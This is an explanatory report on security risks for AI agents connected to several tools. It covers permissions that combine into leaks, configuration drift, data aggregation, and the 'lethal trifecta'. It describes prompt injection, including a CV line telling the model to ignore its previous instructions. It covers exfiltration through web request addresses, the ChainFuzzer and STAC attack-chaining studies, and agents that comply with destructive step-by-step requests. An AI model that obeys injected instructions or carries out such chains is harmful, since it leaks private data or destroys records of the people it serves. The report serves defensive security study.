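# Configuration drift and cross-system data aggregation as security risks for multi-tool AI agents

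## AI agents, their tools and their permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Companies connect agents to several systems at once because most office work involves more than one. Each connection comes with a permission, which is a rule that lets the agent use one tool or one kind of data. This arrangement creates security problems because an agent with many connections can do harm that no single connection allows, either by chaining permitted actions or by combining data that was harmless when separate. Approved permissions, tool definitions and settings also tend to change later, which is called configuration drift.

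A simple hypothetical example is a company assistant that reads HR records, a shared calendar and web pages, and sends email only to colleagues.

### How an agent acts

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to find a day this month when their whole team is free and invite them to lunch. The program sends the model this request along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model outputs text, part of which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program, which alone has direct access to the calendar and the HR database, makes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output.

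The assistant might fetch the team's names from the HR system, use them in a calendar query, open a restaurant's web page to check the opening hours, and then send the email. By the time it writes the email, the context holds HR data, calendar data and a stranger's web page, and the model can draw on all of them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may request tools and resources many times, and that each request changes what the model has to work with.

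Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The agent's program, called the client, connects to an MCP server in front of each system, which offers that system's tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits in July, though downloads are probably a better measure of developers' interest than of working deployments. Its sample tool call gives a method (call a tool), a tool name (search), an argument (otters), and the client's name and version. It doesn't include what the agent did before or what it will do with the answer. The July version of the protocol also removed sessions, so each request is now independent. Even the old sessions linked one client to one server, and the protocol has never given a calendar server a way to see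 what the same agent had just read from the HR system.

### How an agent gets its access

Every tool call runs under some identity, which the receiving system uses to decide what to return. The tidiest arrangement is OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how it works for MCP. The client first sends a request without credentials. The server rejects it and names the scope it requires, which is a labelled portion of access such as "files:read". The client then opens a browser window where the user agrees, and an authorization server issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to every later request. Each token works for only one server, and an MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other, so someone who steals the assistant's calendar token can't use it to open the HR records.

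When the agent later needs more access, such as "files:write", the server returns an error and the client requests the old scopes and the new one together. The designers chose this so that users would not lose earlier grants whenever an agent needed a new one. But the procedure never removes a scope, so an agent's access can grow over time without any single large request. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and servers that run locally should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice means whatever keys the local settings contain.

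Some agents act in their own name instead of a user's. Companies usually give such an agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Cruder methods are also common. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people who give an agent their own passwords, and developers who give one long-lived API keys that let anyone who holds them use a whole service. They also describe agents that run on an employee's computer with all of that employee's rights.

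Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) report that company agents usually run under the "user context" of whoever created them, inheriting that person's permissions. If the creator is allowed to read patients' health records, so is the agent, and it can then pass that access to another agent with lower clearance. An approval form can therefore understate an agent's effective access, which is everything it can reach and do, including through inherited, indirect and leftover permissions.

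Asking the user to approve each action is a weak safeguard. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were no doubt correct, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Fisher and Galluzzo explain that frequent prompts train people to click "allow" to keep their work moving. Users' ability to revoke permissions also varies between systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents give users continuing control over the permissions they have granted, while few of the systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke a permission.

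In a standard Model Context Protocol (MCP) deployment, each user authorizes each server separately. MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, which the protocol's maintainers have declared stable, moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff log-ins. In the version that Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes, an administrator authorizes a connector once, and employees inherit it through their existing groups and roles. Having the connections in one place makes them easier to examine together, but the administrator still approves each connector separately.

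The consent screen and the token each cover one server, and companies tend to divide responsibility the same way. The HR team is responsible for HR records and knows who should read them, but it has no authority over the mail system and may not have a list of what else the agent can reach.

### What the company approved

The assistant went through four reviews, and each reviewer had good reasons to say yes.

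| Permission | Who approved it | Why it looked acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Read HR records | HR team | The assistant cannot alter a record, and it takes over routine questions about leave and reporting lines |
| Read the shared calendar | Office administrators | Every employee can already see the calendar |
| Read web pages | IT security | The pages are public, and reading them changes nothing in the company's systems |
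| Send email to colleagues only | Mail administrators | No message can go to an outside address |

The HR connection runs under a service account, because the HR system has no setting narrower than "read". The calendar and email connections run under the account of the employee using the assistant. The company recorded these settings as its baseline, the configuration it reviewed and approved.

The mail administrators checked where messages could go. Nobody asked them to consider what the assistant might have read before it wrote one.

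### Least privilege, confused deputies and prompt injection

All four reviewers were applying some version of least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) and gives a practical reason why companies fell short of it. They could not reissue an employee's access rights for every new task, so they granted access by role. According to the paper, agents don't have this problem because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Software can therefore work out the necessary permissions when it assigns a task and withhold all other credentials, so the agent cannot misuse them.

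Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Even if those actions were predictable, least privilege would limit permissions to what each job requires without addressing the risk of combining them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent can read an output, transform it, write it somewhere else and trigger a further process, using permissions that each look innocuous. Reviewing permissions one at a time misses the risk in the resulting configuration. It can also miss an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others. The lunch request requires both the HR system and email, so least privilege would allow the agent to use both.

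A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone who lacks that authority tricked it. The system that receives the program's request complies because the credentials are valid. For example, an employee who may not open HR files could ask an AI assistant for a colleague's home address, and the HR system would return it because the assistant's service account can read it. The attack can also happen without a language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP proxy servers, which connect clients to an outside service. A malicious client exploits the way these servers handle identities and remembered consent to obtain an authorization code without the user's proper agreement.

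Language models add a new way to confuse a deputy, called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this by marking the typed text as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model enforces no such boundary. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. In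 their survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and list it among six basic flaws in how agents are built.

David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" and that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. This is an inference from how current models work, not a proof, and the same article lists techniques that make attacks less likely to succeed. David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Web pages are therefore a risk for the company's assistant, even though they look like the most harmless entry in the table. IT security approved them because reading them alters nothing, but any page the assistant opens may contain instructions a stranger wrote for the model.

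### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the work of that agency's cyber security centre, its Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, and two American bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. They sort the risks into five categories:

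- **Privilege risks** come from access broader than the job requires. One example is a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it should see only that of the user who is asking.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure choices at set-up, such as third-party components with excessive rights or poor separation between agents.
- **Behaviour risks** cover agents that act in ways their developers did not expect, and agents that attackers manipulate.
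- **Structural risks** come from the links between agents, tools and the outside world, through which one error or one compromised component can affect the rest.
- **Accountability risks** arise because long chains of decisions and bulky, fragmented logs make it hard to establish what caused an outcome.

The agencies illustrate the risks of privilege with an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write across the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch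 and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that, even when the request comes from someone outside the IT group. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither requires unusual conditions or techniques.

The agencies' warnings about configuration mostly concern permissions that go out of date. If a system checks an agent's rights only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. Incomplete or outdated lists of permitted actions can also give an agent more access than intended. The agencies recommend checking authorization at every request, logging changes to identities and privileges, and auditing regularly for configuration drift.

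The agencies give data aggregation only a short paragraph. They observe that agent systems gather user prompts, company documents and secrets such as API keys, which makes them an attractive target for theft. Booth and colleagues come closer to aggregation in the fuller sense, where joining data from several sources reveals more than any one source did. They ask the public how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user has the right to see the combined result, but they don't offer answers of their own. The NCCoE, which runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more (*Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

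The agencies argue that examining each component separately is insufficient because risks often emerge from interactions between components, and they recommend methods that treat the system as a whole. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the company should not have connected its assistant to HR records. Yet the NIST paper's candidate uses include office agents with managed access to multiple data sources, and security agents that handle especially sensitive data. Organisations that want those uses will need other ways to deal with the risks.

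Three problems span the agencies' categories. First, permissions can combine. If the assistant may read HR records and email colleagues, it can email a record to a colleague who has no right to see it. Second, data can combine. A run of Tuesday absences in the calendar, a leave entry in the HR system and a clinic's published opening hours might together suggest an illness that none of them mentions, and the assistant could infer it without sending anything to anyone. Third, configurations can change. If an administrator adds an outside supplier to the list of permitted email recipients, the reason the mail administrators gave for their approval no longer holds, while the HR team's approval stays on file unchanged.

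## How individually safe permissions combine into a harmful capability

To know whether a set of permissions is dangerous, someone has to work out everything an agent could do with all of them together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers a small formal model for this. Its central theorem is that two sets of permissions can each be safe alone but unsafe together.

### Capabilities, rules and closure

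The model starts from a list of capabilities, which are outcomes an agent can bring about with one permission or with several together. Each permission also counts as a capability. The model then adds rules. Each rule has one or more preconditions and a result, and it applies only when every precondition is present. This structure is a directed hypergraph, in which capabilities are nodes and each rule is an arrow that can start from several nodes at once. In Spera's example, a system that books a trip to Paris can find the best price only when it has the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

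The closure of a set of permissions A is everything that follows from A under the rules, including A itself. We compute it by starting with A, adding the results of every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, and repeating until a pass adds nothing new. The process must stop because the list of capabilities is finite and nothing is removed from the set. A is safe when its closure contains no outcome that the company forbids.

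Four rules are enough to show how this works for the company's assistant:

1. Read HR records → private data in the model's context.
2. Read web pages → a stranger's text in the model's context.
3. Private data in context + email to colleagues → private data reaches a colleague who has no right to it.
4. Private data in context + a stranger's text in context + email to outside addresses → a stranger obtains private data.

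The assistant also has its calendar permission, but none of these rules uses it.

| Pass | Email to colleagues only | Outside email added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | HR records, calendar, web pages, email to colleagues | The same four permissions, plus outside email |
| First | Rules 1 and 2 fire, adding private data and a stranger's text | Rules 1 and 2 fire, with the same results |
| Second | Rule 3 fires, adding the leak to a colleague; rule 4 still lacks outside email | Rules 3 and 4 both fire, adding the leak to a colleague and the theft by a stranger |
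| Third | Nothing new, so the closure has seven members | Nothing new, so the closure has nine members |

Whether the middle column is safe depends on what the company forbids. If it forbids only theft by a stranger, the original configuration is safe and adding outside email makes it unsafe. If it also forbids leaks between colleagues, the assistant was already unsafe when the company approved it. None of the four reviewers listed the forbidden outcomes, because the company asked each of them about only one permission.

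A closure describes what could happen. When rule 4 fires, theft is possible, but it still requires an attacker to plant instructions and a model to follow them. Experiments are needed to measure how often models follow such instructions.

### Why two safe sets can have an unsafe union

Removing a permission from a safe set always leaves a safe set. Any rule that fires for the smaller set also fires for the larger one, so the larger set's closure contains the smaller set's closure. If the larger closure contains nothing forbidden, neither does the smaller one.

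Adding permissions carries no such guarantee. Spera's counterexample has two permissions, one forbidden outcome, and a rule that produces the outcome when both permissions are present. Suppose the first permission is reading HR records, the second is emailing outside addresses, and the forbidden outcome is an HR record in an outside mailbox, whether through an attack or a mistake. The closure of each permission alone contains only that permission, because the rule requires both. Each permission is therefore safe on its own, but the closure of the two together contains the forbidden outcome.

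An ordinary graph, in which each arrow runs from one capability to one other, cannot correctly show a capability that requires two permissions together. An arrow from "read HR records" to "HR record in an outside mailbox" would mean that reading the records is sufficient, so the graph would flag every agent that answers questions about leave. Without the arrow, the graph would miss the danger. Anything reachable from a combined set would already be reachable from one of its members, so the union of two safe sets would always count as safe. Spera acknowledges that one can add an artificial node meaning "has both permissions", but deciding when that node becomes active still requires a joint rule.

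Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the same problem "semantic privilege escalation", meaning a series of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended authorisation. This describes the harm well, but it depends on somebody having decided what the intended authorisation was. Spera's model at least makes that step explicit, because it requires a list of forbidden outcomes.

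Checking every pair of permissions would catch the two-part counterexample but miss Rule 4, which is triggered only by HR access, web access and outside email together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for similar three-part failures, though among updates that agents make to their own memory, instructions and tools rather than among permissions. The study kept only triples in which the agent was safe and useful with none of the updates, with any one and with any two, and then switched on all three. On simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test suite for agents, 15 of 138 triples produced a safety violation. On another suite, Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 did. These results show that such failures happen, but they come from a single model, Qwen3-32B, and the two rates differ by a factor of about twenty, so they give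 little idea of how many failures a company should expect.

### The lethal trifecta

Rule 4 is a version of the best-known unsafe combination in agent security, which software developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists its three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three collect the private data and send it out. If any part is missing, the attack fails because the agent has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out.

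Such an attack can consist entirely of normal tool actions. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes one across two MCP servers, in which the agent fetches a web page containing hidden text, reads a local file and sends out a URL. Checking each server separately misses the attack path because it runs through the model's context, which neither server controls.

A single tool can supply all three parts. Willison points to GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues filed by anyone, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private material. A tool that reads a mailbox supplies two parts, since the mailbox holds private messages and any stranger can write to it. Outward channels are the easiest to overlook. For Willison, these include any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click.

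That last point undermines the calculation for the company's assistant. When the assistant opens a web page, it sends a request to the site's server. If the model can compose the address itself, it can include an employee's salary, which the site's owner can then read in the server's logs. The permission to read web pages then provides both the untrusted content and the outward channel. A complete list would need a fifth rule, from "read web pages" to "a channel to the outside world", and rule 4 would need to accept that channel in place of email. With those changes, the middle column of the table also ends in theft. The restriction to internal email protects the HR records only if the company also closes this route, for example by letting the assistant open only a fixed list of addresses that the model can't alter.

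According to Willison, vendors usually fixed the reported cases by blocking the outward channel. That doesn't help people who combine tools from different suppliers, as MCP encourages them to do, and Willison advises them to avoid combining the three parts at all. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a slightly less strict policy, which must remove one part or put a check on it rather than rely on the model to recognise malicious intent. The paper adds that an agent with all three parts can cause harm while following its task.

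The trifecta is a good test for theft but too lenient as a general test for leaks, because an accidental leak requires only private data and a way to send it outside. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives reading confidential documents and sending external email as a combination to prohibit, without mentioning untrusted content. A reviewer who objected only when all three parts of the trifecta were present would approve an agent that could email a salary list to the wrong supplier by mistake.

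### How many combinations there are to review

A set of n tools contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples. For 32 tools, that is 496 pairs and 4,960 triples. Reviewing the triples at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. A set of 100 tools contains 161,700 triples. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) cites a commercial MCP gateway with a catalogue of up to 3,616 tools. That catalogue would contain nearly 7.9 billion triples, although a single agent would rarely have access to all of it. Every change also requires more review. Adding one tool to an agent that has 32 creates 32 new pairs and 496 new triples.

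Checking one particular set takes little computation by comparison. Spera gives a standard algorithm in which each rule has a counter that starts at its number of preconditions. Whenever the algorithm reaches a capability, it subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. The running time is proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the largest number of preconditions in any rule. With 100 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three preconditions each, this is about 3,100 steps, which a computer completes almost instantly.

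One run can also replace many separate checks, because every subset of a safe set is safe. A safe result for all 100 permissions shows that all 161,700 triples and every larger combination are safe too. If the result is unsafe, the company can find a cause by removing the permissions one at a time, computing the closure again after each removal, and putting a permission back only if the set is safe without it. For the assistant with outside email, with theft as the only forbidden outcome and the original four rules, this procedure discards the calendar and internal email. It leaves HR records, web pages and outside email, which form a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing any one of them makes the set safe.

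The algorithm is fast because people have already done the difficult part. Before the closure calculation can begin, they have to work out which of the 4,960 triples are dangerous and write that knowledge down as rules.

Sorting tools into a few broad types and writing rules about those types can reduce the work. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried this on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry, labelled each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. When examined alone, 651 of the skills passed. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and their scanner flagged 22.25% of them.

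Most of these warnings were false. In a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, weighted by how common each combination was, a human auditor confirmed 18.2% as real risks. The most frequent combination, reading files and sending data out, appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs, but the auditor confirmed only 2 of the 20 examples sampled. The scanner matched patterns in text as well as code, so a line of documentation that mentioned calling a service could count as the ability to call it. The audit is also limited because one person made all the final judgments after seeing the verdicts of two language models. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the pairs are truly risky, assuming that a pair's overlapping matches are either all real or all false. Even at that rate, one registry would contain more than 8,000 risky pairs, and a scanner that examines one skill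 at a time would miss all of them.

### Testing the paper's claims

Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. It uses if-then rules that fire when all their conditions hold, which logicians call Horn clauses. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski worked out their closure in 1976. Security researchers had also encountered the problem before. Wang and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Daryl McCullough, which showed that two systems can each prevent secrets from influencing their public outputs but lose that property when connected. They also cite COVERT, a 2015 tool that searched for permission leaks between Android apps. Spera claims that the application to AI agents is new, along with several results about how hard the resulting problems are.

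The paper is a single-author preprint, and a footnote reports a provisional patent on its methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in such checks being needed. This hardly matters for the central theorem, because its proof uses only three nodes and one rule, and anyone can verify it. Some of the other results fail when checked as closely.

Theorem 9.4 states that deciding whether a given set of permissions is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast general method. The theorem can't be right unless P = NP, which almost no computer scientist believes, because a fast method follows from the definition. For a set of ten permissions, the test computes the closure of the full set to confirm that it is unsafe, then repeats the computation ten times, leaving out a different permission each time, to confirm that each smaller set is safe. Nothing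 smaller needs checking, because subsets of safe sets are safe, so the test takes only eleven runs of a fast algorithm. The proof relies on the supposed hardness of another problem, recognising a minimal set that includes at least one member of every group in a list, but the same one-at-a-time test solves that problem too. Spera (2026) repeats the coNP-completeness claim in *Capability Safety as Datalog*.

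Finding every minimal unsafe set is hard, if only because there can be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome has 20 preconditions, and either of two permissions can supply each one. An attacker needs one permission from each of the 20 pairs, so 40 permissions produce 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million. This could be a problem for a company that wants a complete list of dangerous combinations, but not for one that only wants to check its current configuration.

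Theorem 8.4 also fails on the paper's own counterexample. It states that the growth of the closure is submodular, which means that permissions have diminishing returns, so two together add no more than the sum of what each adds alone. In the three-node example, each permission adds one capability to an empty set, but the two together add three, because having both also produces the forbidden outcome. Joint rules are dangerous because they produce increasing returns. The paper relies on the theorem to guarantee the quality of a quick method for choosing which capabilities to acquire, so that guarantee fails too.

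The paper's headline statistic is that 42.6% of 900 real multi-tool task records contain joint dependencies. The records come from two public collections, with rates of 47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other. Spera announces tests on four collections, but the results table lists two of them as pending. The Datalog paper attributes the same percentage to sessions in a telecoms deployment, which doesn't match the original description. The figure counts steps that need several inputs, like the price search in the Paris example, and nearly all such steps are harmless. It gives a reason to prefer joint rules to simple graphs when modelling agents, but it doesn't measure how often permissions combine into something forbidden.

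The same caution applies to the comparison of planning methods. In a subset of the records, a conventional planner made scheduling errors in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies, starting a step before all its inputs were ready. Spera's planner made no such errors, but the paper acknowledges that this is true by construction.

The Datalog paper shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database language built from if-then rules. These rules can't express exceptions, so in the model, adding a permission never makes a set safer. The model therefore can't directly represent a tool that reduces danger, such as one that removes names from a document before the assistant sends it. It also treats every capability as permanent once gained, so it ignores the order of events and whether the assistant still has the HR data when it writes the email. Both simplifications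 make the model tend towards unnecessary warnings.

A missing rule, by contrast, can make a dangerous combination of permissions look safe. The first calculation for the assistant gave a reassuring answer because nobody had written down that a web request can carry data out, and the algorithm could not have detected the omission. Muruaga's guarantee for blocking prohibited combinations likewise holds only if the list of combinations is complete. Mistakes in describing the tools can also leave attacks unblocked. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* reports a test in which fifteen language models each wrote a catalogue of manifests for 114 real tools. A manifest is a machine-readable statement of what a tool may read, do and pass on. Combined with expert-written rules, the manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 catalogues still left at least one way for an attack to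 succeed.

### Separation of duty and the limits of checking

Long before they had agents, organisations dealt with unsafe combinations through separation of duty, the principle that no single person should control every step of a sensitive transaction. The employee who adds a supplier to the accounts should not also approve payments to that supplier, because someone with both powers could invent a company and pay it. David Clark and David Wilson made the principle central to their 1987 account of commercial computer security. In the closure model's terms, separation of duty divides a minimal unsafe set between people, so that fraud requires at least two of them to conspire.

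A static version of the rule forbids anyone to hold both powers, while a dynamic version lets a person hold both but not use them on the same transaction or in the same session. The 2004 American standard for role-based access control includes both versions. In Muruaga's proposal, which resembles the dynamic version, the system records what an agent has done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. Ordinary access tokens can't do this because, as Muruaga observes, a token that permits reading documents and sending email contains no rule against leaking the documents by email.

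Agents tend to undo the separation of access that companies create by dividing work among staff. The HR team and the mail administrators have different log-ins, but each group has given the assistant a connection to its system. Splitting the permissions between two agents restores the separation only if the agents can't exchange data. If one agent reads the HR records and passes a summary to another that sends outside email, the risk depends on their combined permissions. Spera states the central theorem in terms of two agents that are each harmless alone.

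All of this assumes that the rules and the list of capabilities stay fixed. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied what happens when they change. They described a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands can change these rights and create new users and files. For example, a command might check that one user owns a file and then give another user the right to read it. They asked whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before.

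Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. The commands that change permissions can imitate any computer program, using newly created rows and columns of the access matrix as memory, so that the right leaks exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found decidable cases, including systems in which each command makes only one elementary change. Two years later, Harrison and Ruzzo showed that the general problem remains undecidable even if commands can never delete anything, provided a command may test two conditions at once. For such systems, the problem becomes decidable if each command tests only one condition.

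The result doesn't rule out analyzing a particular company's configuration, but it shows how much the closure model benefits from a fixed list of capabilities and which agent permissions would remove that benefit. An assistant that only reads records and sends email works within a permission table that others control, whereas one that can create accounts, share folders, start other agents or approve access requests can change the table. A closure computed before such a change may no longer describe what the assistant can reach.

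## Experiments on harmful chains of tool calls

The closure of a set of permissions shows what an agent could do with them, but researchers have to run agents to learn whether they do it. Since 2025, several groups have tested agents on sequences of permitted tool calls that end in harm.

The harm in these tests has three causes. An attacker may instruct the agent, either as its user or by hiding text in content it reads. A tool may itself be malicious. Or an ordinary user's request may happen to carry data across a boundary, with no attacker involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, gives a reason to separate the first two causes. It classifies hiding instructions in a tool's description as manipulation of the tool's interface rather than general instruction hijacking, because the agent reads the description while choosing a tool and may treat its contents as requirements.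 Screening web pages and emails for hidden text would not catch these instructions.

### Searching agents' code for chains

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) built *ChainFuzzer*, a program that looks for dangerous chains of tool calls in an agent's source code and then tries to make the agent carry them out. Its name comes from fuzzing, the practice of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. They ran it on 20 popular open-source agent applications, including AutoGPT and OpenClaw. The 20 applications offered 998 tools in total, and all the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

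ChainFuzzer starts at the sink, the place where data can leave or take effect, and searches backwards for a source. It has a list of risky functions that run system commands, run program code, make network requests, query databases or fill in templates. A tool counts as a sink only if its input can reach one of these functions, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. Of the 998 tools, 199 were sinks.

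ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply each sink's input. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one saves content that the other later reads or runs. Many of the resulting chains make no sense as tasks, so a language model discards those that no agent would plausibly follow. This filtering left 2,388 candidate chains. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found every link correct in 183.

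In the main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is a reasonable part of the job, but together they let whoever wrote the file run code on the machine.

Agents don't reliably follow every chain the code allows, so ChainFuzzer writes a request for each candidate chain, records which tools the agent calls, and corrects the request wherever the agent strayed. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended path 27% of the time with the first drafts and 95% of the time with the corrected requests. ChainFuzzer then inserts a harmful test input, either in the user's message or in content that a tool brings in, and checks whether it reaches the sink. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the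 input and tries again.

It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. The whole search took 68 hours, and the first vulnerability in an application appeared after 19 minutes on average.

In 140 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from outside content, such as a web page. These cases apply to attackers who can only plant text where an agent will find it. In the other 225, the input came from a malicious user, which matters mostly when the agent runs on someone else's server, because a person who runs AutoGPT on their own laptop can already type any command they like. For system commands, the largest group with 121 cases, Wu and colleagues required only that the attacker's text influence what reached the risky function. For the other four kinds, they also checked for a further sign of harm, such as a database returning extra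 rows.

These results show that dangerous chains are easy to find and that agents can be made to follow them. They don't show how often an agent would go wrong in normal use, because ChainFuzzer kept rewriting its requests until the agent complied. In a further test on 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities, the original harmful input worked in 18% of 500 trials, while altered versions worked in 89%. The model's own safeguards therefore seem to stop most unaltered inputs but few persistent attempts. The 89% is a high estimate, because the sample contained only vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already triggered.

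### What the 83% figure means

Wu and colleagues calculate that 83% of the vulnerabilities they found (302 of 365) required several tools, and they conclude that testing tools one at a time would miss most of the security problems in deployed agents. However, the percentage covers only the vulnerabilities their method found, and they built the method to find chains of tool calls.

ChainFuzzer examined about twelve candidate chains per sink. The search has few chances to record a single-tool vulnerability for a tool that is dangerous by itself, but many chains can end at that same tool. The 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities outnumber the 199 sinks, so some sinks must be counted more than once. Counting dangerous tools instead of the routes to them could give a quite different percentage.

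The list of sinks also leaves out most of the ways an agent can cause harm. For the company's assistant, ChainFuzzer would examine the tool that opens web pages, because it makes network requests. But ChainFuzzer would record a vulnerability only if someone could direct a request to an internal address. It would ignore a request that carried an employee's salary to an outside site, as well as an HR record emailed to the wrong colleague, since email isn't on the list. Single-tool faults are missing too, such as a search function that returns records the user has no right to see.

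When the researchers removed the part of ChainFuzzer that builds chains, the number of vulnerabilities it found fell from 365 to 63. They take this as evidence that most of the findings depend on several tools working together. But the full results include exactly 63 single-tool vulnerabilities, and a search that can't build chains could hardly find any other kind.

To estimate the true share of vulnerabilities that require a chain of tool calls, researchers would have to collect vulnerabilities regardless of how many tools they involve, for example from a company's incident reports.

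### Leading an agent through harmless-looking steps

*STAC* (sequential tool attack chaining), first released by Li, He and colleagues in September 2025, studies attackers who instruct an agent directly, either as its user or through a user's account they have taken over. The attacker makes one innocent-looking request at a time. In one example, the agent compresses an important document to save space, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then clears out old archives, destroying the only remaining copy.

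Language models generated these attacks automatically. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is obviously harmful. A verifier runs each call in a simulated workplace and repairs any that fail, so every chain in the final collection can be carried out. Another model writes user messages that would naturally lead to the early calls. A planner then talks to the agent under test and has up to three turns to obtain the final call, adapting to the agent's replies. A judge counts the attack as successful only if it fully achieves its goal. The collection has 483 attacks, set in banking, travel, office work and other simulated environments.

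| Model running the agent | Attack succeeded by first turn | Attack succeeded by third turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |
| Average | 80.0% | 91.2% |

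Agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases. Magistral-Small did better than the others mainly because it sometimes couldn't complete the task.

The agents under test received a prewritten conversation in which they appeared to have already carried out the early steps, so only the final step was tested live. Li and colleagues argue, plausibly, that someone who controls an account could forge such a history, but the success rates apply only to attackers who can do that. The researchers list a fully live version as future work.

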